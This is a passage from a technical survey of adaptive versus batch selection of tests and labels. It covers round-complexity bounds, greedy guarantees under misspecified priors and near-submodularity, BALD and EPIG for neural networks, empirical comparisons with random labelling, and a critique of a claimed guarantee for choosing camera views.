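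2. Each round thus removes, on average, at least a fraction ε/2 of the tests whose gains are still close to the maximum. After a number of rounds proportional to log n, there are probably none left, so the largest gain has fallen by a factor of at least 1 − ε/2.
3. After repeating this a number of times proportional to log k, the largest gain is so small that even k more tests would add almost nothing.

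The constants are very large. For 1,000 tests, a budget of 100 and ε = 0.1, the proof's upper bound is about 37,000 rounds, whereas checking the result after every test takes only 100. The theorem describes how the number of rounds grows for very large budgets, but a laboratory can't use it to plan how many rounds to run.

Some problems need many rounds. Suppose 1,023 balls are divided into ten groups of 1, 2, 4, and so on up to 512 balls. The planner does not know which balls are in which group, but picking a ball reveals all the members of its group. The value is the number of groups represented among the balls picked. A sequential policy can pick each ball from a new group, so it finds all ten groups with ten balls. Ten balls picked at once come from only about 3.7 groups on average, because most of them belong to the largest groups. With 100 groups that double in size in the same way,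 picking 100 balls at once would find about seven groups on average, while picking them sequentially would find all 100.

Esfandiari and colleagues use this example to prove that no policy can guarantee a constant fraction of the best sequential value if its number of rounds grows more slowly than log n. They also prove that policies with a fixed batch size r can guarantee at most a fraction of order (log r)²/r. The objective is adaptive submodular, so adaptive submodularity alone does not prevent these losses. Picking either of two balls from the same group reveals the same group, so the outcomes are dependent and the 63% guarantee for fixed selections does not apply.

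### Rounds and cost when there is a goal

Reaching a goal can take far more devices when they can't be chosen adaptively, even if outcomes are independent. Suppose a camera covers 11 of the 12 rooms in a building, and any room is equally likely to be the one it misses. Each room can also have its own sensor, which never fails. To cover every room, an engineer who sees which one the camera misses needs only the camera and one sensor. An engineer who has to order everything in advance needs 12 sensors, six times as many devices. But if the budget is two devices, ordering the camera and any one sensor in advance covers 11.08 rooms on average, or 92% of them.

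When outcomes are independent, a few rounds remove most of the additional cost. *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna, 2018) showed that a logarithmic number of rounds is both necessary and sufficient to come close to the best sequential cost. *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2021) gave a sharper trade-off between rounds and cost. When values are whole numbers, r rounds are enough to keep the cost within a factor of order Q^(1/r) × log Q of the best sequential policy's. For Q = 1,000, Q^(1/r) falls from 1,000 with one round to 32 with two, 10 with three and 3.2 with six. With about log Q rounds it is constant, leaving a factor of order log Q, which no efficient algorithm can avoid even with unlimited rounds.

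In Ghuge and colleagues' main model, the planner fixes an order of tests for each round and can stop partway down the list. In the camera example, a single list with the camera first and the 12 sensors after it uses 7.5 devices on average, because the engineer stops as soon as every room is covered. That is fewer than 12 but still many more than two. Ghuge and colleagues also prove that about log Q rounds are enough if the planner must commit to each round's whole set of tests.

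Ghuge and colleagues tested their algorithms on set-cover problems built from real data, with about 1,200 items. Costs fell sharply over the first few rounds, and six or seven rounds were nearly as good as full adaptivity. They also tested a version for dependent outcomes on optimal decision trees, where about six rounds were enough. These results are more useful for planning than the asymptotic bounds, although six rounds may not be enough for every problem.

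Esfandiari and colleagues prove that, when outcomes are dependent, their variable-batch policy reaches the goal with high probability within a number of rounds proportional to log n × log(nQ/η). Its expected number of tests is at most about ln(nQ/η)/(1 − ε) times that of the best sequential policy.

### Influence when only the neighbours are visible

In the influence problem where the company sees only which of a recipient's immediate friends adopt the product, expected gains can rise, as Golovin and Krause's counterexample showed. Peng and Chen nevertheless prove in *Adaptive Influence Maximization with Myopic Feedback* that a fixed selection of recipients keeps at least a quarter of the best policy's value. Their proof turns any policy into a random fixed selection. It draws one complete path through the policy's decision tree, with the probability that the policy would follow it, and gives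 the product to everyone on that path without waiting for feedback. The following steps bound the loss:

1. Imagine that every recipient has three independent chances to persuade each friend, while the policy still sees and reacts only to the first. The additional chances can only increase the number of adopters.
2. Compare what a new recipient adds here with what the same person adds in the fixed selection when every recipient has two chances. For the earlier recipients, the company has seen the first chance, but the other two remain random, as in the fixed selection. Any friends persuaded by the first chance only leave fewer new people to reach.
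3. The new recipient's first two chances therefore add at most the two-chance gain. The third chance adds at most the same amount again. The policy with three chances is thus worth at most twice the fixed selection with two.
4. Giving each recipient two chances instead of one at most doubles the number of adopters. The policy is therefore worth at most 2 × 2 = 4 times the fixed selection.

The recruiters and customers in the earlier example form the kind of network Peng and Chen use for a lower bound, so the adaptivity gap is between 1.58 and 4. A fixed greedy selection obtains at least 63% of the best fixed selection's value, and therefore at least 16% of the best policy's. Peng and Chen prove separately that the adaptive greedy policy also obtains at least 63% of the best fixed selection's value, so it has the same 16% guarantee.

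Peng and Chen also show that neither greedy method can guarantee more than 60.6% of the best policy's value. In the worst case, the fixed greedy selection achieves at least as high a fraction as the adaptive greedy policy. So a company that uses the greedy rule and sees only immediate friends may gain little by waiting, although a different adaptive rule could still do better.

### What one look can be worth

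Barak and Talgam-Cohen also recently studied how much a planner gains from a single observation. In their problem, a drone collects samples with known rewards. Collecting each sample uses a random amount of battery power, and if the battery runs out, the drone loses everything it has collected. A drone that never checks its battery has to decide in advance which samples to collect and when to stop. With one check, it can choose the rest of its route based on the remaining power.

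Checking results once provably multiplies the best expected reward by at most 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, compared with never checking, and some problems reach this factor. Checking after every sample can double the best expected reward. In problems where it does, full adaptivity therefore earns at least 2/1.69, or about 1.18, times as much as a single check.

A policy that makes a constant number of checks can come within a constant factor of the best sequential policy, however many samples there are. The proven factor is 6.44 plus a small term that shrinks as the number of checks grows. The previous best guarantee was a factor of 8, and it required a check after every sample. These results concern a budget that can run out unexpectedly, so they do not apply directly to labels or medical tests.

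### Choosing a batch size when waiting has a price

If each round of waiting has a fixed cost, the planner can compare it with the cost of the tests that waiting would save. In the two-drug example, the doctor can order two $10 tests at once, or order one and add the second only if the first points to drug B. Both plans lead to the same choice of drug. Waiting saves the second test with probability 0.56, or $5.60 on average, but adds a second round with probability 0.44. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if a round costs less than $5.60/0.44, or $12.73.

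With more tests, the planner must also choose how many to order in each round. Suppose a company wants to find the cut-off among 1,023 voice messages, which has 1,024 possible positions, and each label costs $1. A batch of r evenly spaced labels divides the remaining cut-offs into r + 1 groups, so three labels per round reduce 1,024 cut-offs to 256, 64, 16, 4 and finally 1. The table lists the smallest number of labels that always finds the cut-off in a given number of rounds. It leaves out six to nine rounds because none of these options is ever cheaper than both five rounds and ten rounds.

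| Rounds | Labels in each round | Total labels | Cheapest if one round costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | less than $1 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | $1 to $4 |
| 4 | 5, 5, 5, 4 | 19 | $4 to $9 |
| 3 | 10, 9, 9 | 28 | $9 to $34 |
| 2 | 31, 31 | 62 | $34 to $961 |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | more than $961 |

If a round takes a day and each day of delay costs $20, three rounds are cheapest, at $88 ($28 for labels and $60 for waiting). Ordering labels one at a time would cost $210, and ordering them all at once $1,043. Cutting the rounds from ten to five adds only five labels, but cutting them from two to one adds 961.

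## Greedy selection with wrong priors and learned models

The guarantees for the greedy policy assume that the planner knows the true prior and that the expected gain from a label or test never rises as results come in. In practice, the prior is an estimate, and many objectives only roughly satisfy the second condition. Weaker guarantees hold if both errors are limited. With neural networks, nobody can check either assumption, so the best evidence comes from comparing active selection with random selection.

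### A prior that is wrong by a bounded factor

Suppose the true prior is p, but the planner computes expected gains with another prior p′, where c × p(φ) ≤ p′(φ) ≤ d × p(φ) for every realization φ. Golovin and Krause point out that the greedy policy is then α-approximate with α = d/c. When computing a test's expected gain, p′ gives each realization between c and d times its correct weight, up to a rescaling that changes every test's gain by the same factor. If no test ever lowers the value, the chosen test's true expected gain is therefore at least c/d of the largest.

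This bound can be very pessimistic. Suppose ten sensors each work with probability 0.5, independently, but the engineer believes the probability is 0.6. The engineer's probability that all ten work is then 1.2¹⁰ times the true value, and the engineer's probability that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰ times the true value. So α is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the guarantee falls from 63% to 1.7%. But the error multiplies every sensor's expected gain by 1.2, so the greedy policy picks the same sensors as it would with the correct prior and keeps its 63% guarantee.

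Only errors that distort some gains more than others can change the greedy choice. If the engineer believes that some of the sensors work with probability 0.6 and others with probability 0.4, the estimated gains are 1.2 and 0.8 times the true ones. Then α is 1.5 and the guarantee is 49%, regardless of the number of sensors.

If p′ assigns the true realization zero probability, c is zero and there is no guarantee. A learner with exact labels would then rule out the true hypothesis before requesting any labels.

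The theorem also requires the objective to be adaptive submodular under the true prior, which the planner does not know. A planner who can check this condition only under p′ still has a guarantee, but a weaker one. The greedy policy obtains at least 63% of the best value as measured by p′, and switching to p changes the ratio between two policies' average values by a factor of at most d/c. The greedy policy therefore obtains at least 63%/α of the best value under p, which is 42% for α = 1.5.

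*In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a policy trained under one prior and used under another. Changing the prior changes how often each case occurs, but not how often the policy fails in that case. If the policy fails 5% of the time in training and no case is more than three times as common in use as in training, it fails at most 15% of the time in use.

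### Learning the prior from repeated problems

An engineer who equips many similar buildings can learn how reliable the sensors are along the way. In 2013, Gabillon, Kveton and colleagues, in *Adaptive Submodular Maximization in Bandit Setting*, studied problems of this kind. A policy runs K tests in each of n episodes. Test i succeeds with an unknown probability p_i, independently of everything else, and adds nothing if it fails. The planner knows how much the test would add if it succeeded, written ḡ_i(ψ), so its expected gain is p_i × ḡ_i(ψ). The method works as follows:

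1. Run every test once.
2. In episode t, compute (p̂_i + √(2 ln(t − 1)/s_i)) × ḡ_i(ψ) for each remaining test. Here s_i is the number of times that test i has run in earlier episodes, and p̂_i is the fraction of those runs that succeeded.
3. Run the test with the largest result, and return to step 2 until K tests are complete.
4. Update p̂_i and s_i, and start the next episode.

The square-root term is a margin for error. It is large for tests that have rarely been run, so the policy keeps trying them until there is good evidence that they are worse.

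Regret is the total value that the policy loses, over all episodes, compared with a greedy policy that knows the true probabilities. Gabillon and colleagues prove that expected regret over n episodes grows at most in proportion to log n, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. Mistakes early in an episode add more to the bound, because more of the value is still to come. Since regret is measured against the greedy policy, learning cannot improve on that policy's 63% guarantee.

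The constants can be large. In the twelve-room building, the best first sensor is Z, with an expected gain of 3.5 rooms. Sensor X has an expected gain of 3 and covers 6 rooms if it works. In the proof, X must have run 8 × (6/0.5)² × ln n, or 1,152 ln n, times before the policy is unlikely to install it first by mistake. For 10,000 buildings, this is about 10,600, more than the number of buildings, so the bound is not useful. For a million buildings, it is about 15,900.

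Learning was much faster in an experiment with 500 movies and the ratings of about 6,000 users. Each question asked whether a genre was one of the user's five favourites, and the value was the percentage of movies in the favourite genres found so far. Real preferences are correlated, but a greedy policy that assumed independence always obtained at least 84% of the value of one that accounted for the correlations. The learning policy approached the value of the policy that assumed independence, and it chose questions reasonably well after a few hundred users.

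This method does not fit generalized binary search, because the probability mass a label eliminates depends on the unknown prior. Gabillon and colleagues report that for a version of that problem, Wen and colleagues found a near-optimal method that never has to ask a question just to learn about the prior, because each completed search reveals the true hypothesis, whichever questions were asked.

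The known bounds are weaker when the planner sees only the total value of each selection. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) describes a 2022 method for choosing sets in advance. The method's regret, measured against 63% of the best value, grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T rounds.

### Objectives that nearly satisfy the condition

If the prior is right but expected gains can rise, the guarantee depends on how much they rise. Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, measure this with the adaptive submodularity ratio:

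γ = min over ψ and π of [Σ_e P(π runs e | ψ) × Δ(e|ψ)] / Δ(π|ψ).

Here ψ contains at most ℓ observations, and π is a policy with at most k tests. The numerator is what the policy would add on average if every test kept its current expected gain, and the denominator is what the policy actually adds on average. The ratio is 1 for all ℓ and k exactly when the objective is adaptive submodular, and it is smaller when later tests gain more than they would if run now.

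For an adaptive monotone objective, the greedy policy with ℓ tests obtains at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γℓ/k) of the best value achievable with k tests. The proof is almost the same as before, except that a policy with k tests can now add as much as k/γ times the largest expected gain, instead of k times.

Suppose a customer will respond to exactly one of k advertisements, each equally likely. Every advertisement has an expected gain of 1/k at the start, but if all the others fail, the last one has a gain of 1. A policy that tries them in turn until one works always reaches the customer and uses (k + 1)/2 advertisements on average. The ratio is therefore (k + 1)/(2k). For k = 10, this is 0.55, which guarantees the greedy policy 42% of the best value, but the greedy policy is optimal here because all the advertisements are equally good.

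Fujii and Sakaue prove that the ratio is never lower than this when advertisements reach customers directly, even if the advertisements' effects on a customer depend on each other. If customers can also influence one another, the ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Yong and colleagues had earlier defined ζ as the largest factor by which any test's expected gain can rise. Fujii and Sakaue show that γ is always at least 1/ζ, a bound that can be much easier to use but may give a weaker guarantee. With ten advertisements, ζ is 10, which guarantees only 9.5% of the optimal value.

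The ratio gives no guarantee for the value of information in its worst cases. In the two-drug example, each test is worth nothing at the start, but two tests together are worth $41, so the ratio and the guarantee are both zero. For choosing features in linear regression, Fujii and Sakaue bound the ratio using the smallest eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrices. A single pair of features with a correlation of 0.9 lowers this bound to 0.1 or less, so the guarantee is at most 10%.

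Weitzman and Sabato extend the guarantee to policies that are not exactly greedy. It uses their maximal gain ratio β, which is never larger than α. Suppose a policy stops once every remaining gain is below a fixed threshold. If it runs ℓ tests on average and the best policy runs k on average, it obtains at least a fraction

1 − exp(−ℓ / (kβ/γ + 1))

of the best value. For ℓ = k = 10, this is 60% if β and γ are both 1, but only 30% if β is 1.5 and γ is 0.55. An inaccurate prior and an objective that misses the condition therefore compound each other.

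When the policy must reach a goal, Weitzman and Sabato bound its expected number of tests by (OPT × β/γ + 1) × ln(nQ/η) + 2, where OPT is the lowest possible expected number and n is the most tests the policy can run. They prove a similar bound, about twice as large, for a planner who deliberately raises very small prior probabilities.

### Choosing labels for neural networks

A neural network does not come with a list of hypotheses and their probabilities. A common substitute is to train several networks, or to run one network several times with some of its units randomly switched off, and treat the results as samples from the posterior distribution over the network's weights θ. The expected information gain from labelling an example is then

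H(average prediction) − average of H(each network's prediction).

The second term removes the part that comes from noise, as in the earlier formula for entropy reduction. Houlsby and colleagues proposed this rule in 2011 and called it BALD.

Suppose every network gives message A a 50% chance of being a business call. For message B, half the networks give a 90% chance and half give 10%. The average prediction is 50% for both, so a rule that selects the least certain average prediction ranks them equally. The information gain is zero for A but 0.53 bits for B, because B's label helps show which half of the networks is right.

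Near-duplicates are again a problem in batches. Two messages just like B have scores totalling 1.06 bits, but their labels together provide only 0.74 bits. BatchBALD, proposed by Kirsch and colleagues in 2019, therefore scores the information in the whole batch. The number of possible label combinations doubles with each added message, so larger batches require sampling. If labels are independent once θ is fixed, greedy selection obtains at least 63% of the maximum information, as measured under the model, that a batch of that size could provide. However, gains can still rise once labels arrive.

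Information about the weights may not improve the predictions that matter. Suppose the collection contains old messages in French, but all future messages will be in English. The networks may disagree most about the French messages, so BALD would select those first for labeling. In 2023, Bickford Smith and colleagues proposed a prediction-oriented rule called EPIG. It samples examples like those the classifier will handle and measures how much a new label is expected to reduce uncertainty about their labels. A French message would score close to zero if labeling it did not reduce uncertainty about the English ones.

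None of this guarantees that the trained network will be accurate. Using only a few networks may represent the posterior badly, and retraining does not follow Bayes' rule exactly. *Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions* (2026) compared nine selection rules, including BALD and a randomized batch version of it. Random choice ranked between fifth and eighth in four comparisons, so it sometimes beat several of the active rules.

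### Comparisons with random labelling

A fair comparison between an active rule and random selection has to repeat the random selection many times. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) notes that the reported performance of random selection varies by up to 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. A single unlucky random run can therefore make an active rule look much better than it is.

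Active selection often adds little to modern training methods. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) tested it on three image datasets, adding 500 labels at a time and repeating each experiment 20 times. By itself, active selection improved average accuracy over the course of labelling by only 1–4% relative to random choice. Training on altered copies of the images and pretraining the network improved it by up to 60%. Combined with these methods, the best active rules still did significantly better than random choice, but they were almost indistinguishable from one another. Active selection also required retraining the network after each batch, or 20 to 60 times.

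Active selection did not help in another experiment. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on pairs of answers, with a judge choosing the better answer in each pair. The active rule first chose the prompts for which the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs of answers that the model rated most differently. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the rule did no better than random choice with one judge and worse with two others. It also took about 20 times as long per update.

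Active selection made training more stable in one case. When Oh and colleagues trained a small model to give harmless answers, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points because some runs collapsed, while active selection left the score unchanged. They tested only one active selection rule, which did not estimate information gain, and no model with more than 7 billion parameters.

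Active rules can also fail when labels are scarcest. *Benchmarking Active Spot Selection for Cost-Efficient Spatial Transcriptomics* (2026) compared four rules for choosing where in breast cancer tissue to measure gene activity, testing each on four splits of the data, for 16 comparisons per budget.

| Share of places measured | Active selection better than random | Average difference in correlation |
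|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 of 16 | −0.018 |
| 10% | 4 of 16 | −0.012 |
| 30% | 10 of 16 | +0.006 |
| 50% | 12 of 16 | +0.006 |

One likely reason is that a model trained on very few labels cannot yet tell which other labels would be informative. Active selection also needs a pattern in the data to exploit. *Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions* (2026) studied searches for biological perturbations with a desired effect. In simulations with 17,660 candidates, active rules did about as well as random choice when the successful candidates were scattered almost at random, and generally did better as those candidates became more clustered. On one real dataset, several active rules did worse than random choice.

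Whether active selection beats random selection can depend on how error is measured. In *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026), the best actively trained model had a mean squared error 37% lower than the best model trained on randomly selected examples, but a mean absolute error 25% higher. The active rule reduced large errors but increased typical ones. It also used 76,000 labels, compared with 60,000 for random selection.

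Active selection is much more likely to help when there are few possible answers and a good model of each test. In *BioAgent-World* (2026), a system had to determine how far an object had shifted in a simulated robot workspace. After one measurement, active selection found the right answer in seven of nine trials and random selection in four. After three measurements, active selection was right in all nine trials and random selection in five.

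### Language models that choose questions

A language model can use the same principle to decide what to ask a user. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) scores each question by how much the user's answer should reduce the entropy of the possible solutions.

Suppose a model writes 16 equally likely programs that could satisfy an ambiguous request. A question that leaves eight programs whatever the user answers provides 1 bit of information. A question that separates one program from the other 15 provides 0.34 bits on average. Choosing the first question is generalized binary search on the model's own guesses.

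The model's guesses serve as the prior here. The paper notes that the true information gain depends on a distribution over solutions that nobody knows. If none of the 16 programs is what the user wants, the model has in effect given the right program a probability of zero, and even perfectly chosen questions can only lead to a wrong one. The calculation also treats computing time as negligible compared with the effort of answering a question. *BED-LLM* (2025) likewise uses Bayesian experimental design, the general theory of choosing informative experiments, to gather information with language models.

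*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) does the calculation during training to avoid repeating it for each user. A Bayesian agent chooses the questions with the largest expected information gain, and a language model learns to imitate it, but the skill did not carry over to tasks left out of training. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 result by Qiu and colleagues, whose language model did not have to choose what to ask. That model learned to imitate a Bayesian model's predictions and then did well in new recommendation and shopping tasks.

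Information can also guide which feedback a language model receives. In *SynAct* (2026), training on cases chosen by the information in their outcomes worked better than training on cases chosen at random, by entropy or by success rate. The comparison covered eight settings on two benchmarks.

### A claimed guarantee for camera views

Some recent methods for learned models still claim the full 63% guarantee. One of them is by Kamata, Munro and Homma (2026), in *B3-Seg*, who choose camera views to pick out an object in a 3D scene, such as a toy chair. The scene consists of many small translucent blobs, and the method has to decide which ones belong to the object. It keeps two counts for each blob, a for evidence that the blob belongs to the object and b for evidence that it does not. Both start at 1. A Beta distribution with parameters a and b describes the remaining uncertainty about the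 blob. After an initial view, the method repeats the following steps 20 times:

1. Pick 20 random camera positions around the object.
2. For each position, compute how prominently each blob would appear in the image, written τ. Assume that a share a/(a + b) of τ will fall inside the object's outline, and add the two parts of τ to the counts a and b.
3. Add up how much this would reduce the entropy of all the Beta distributions, and choose the position with the largest total.
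4. Have an image model draw the object's actual outline from that position, and update the counts to match.

Kamata and colleagues argue that this objective is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular. In their proof, they keep the share a/(a + b) fixed and argue that another view with the same τ reduces entropy less as a + b grows. They then average over the possible outlines. The table below applies the formula in steps 2 and 3 to a single blob with τ = 1. A nat is a unit of entropy equal to about 1.44 bits.

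| Counts a and b before the view | Expected gain in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.048 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.077 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.075 |
| 10 and 1 | 0.006 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.023 |

The gain can rise even if the share stays fixed. When half of each view's evidence falls inside the outline, the gain rises from 0.048 to 0.077 as the counts go from 1 and 1 to 1.5 and 1.5. This happens because the Beta distribution starts at maximum entropy, where a little evidence hardly changes it. With τ = 10, the gain falls from 0.56 to 0.28, as the proof assumes.

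Real outlines also change the share. Suppose a blob has counts of 10 and 1, so it seems almost certain to belong to the object. If later outlines exclude the blob until the counts are 10 and 10, the gain from another view becomes almost four times as large. Proving that gains fall on average therefore does not establish adaptive submodularity.

The method also departs from the framework more fundamentally, because no realization fixes the outlines in advance. The image model receives a picture of the current beliefs as a hint, so the outline it draws from a given position can depend on the earlier views.

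A simplified version of the method would have a guarantee almost as good as the one claimed. Suppose each view gave one independent yes-or-no reading of each blob, and the method averaged the entropy over both possible readings instead of using a single average outcome. The gain could still rise after a surprising reading, for example from 0.0042 to 0.0045 nats when the counts go from 100 and 1 to 100 and 2, but never by more than 19%. The adaptive submodularity ratio would therefore be at least 0.84, and the greedy policy would obtain at least 57% of the maximum possible information, though this would not guarantee an accurate outline.

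On three test scenes, the method's selections overlapped the true objects by 84.5% on average, compared with 69.6% when the same image model used random camera positions. The improvement was 28 percentage points in one scene and 7 and 9 points in the other two. The method took 12 seconds, compared with 10 for random positions.
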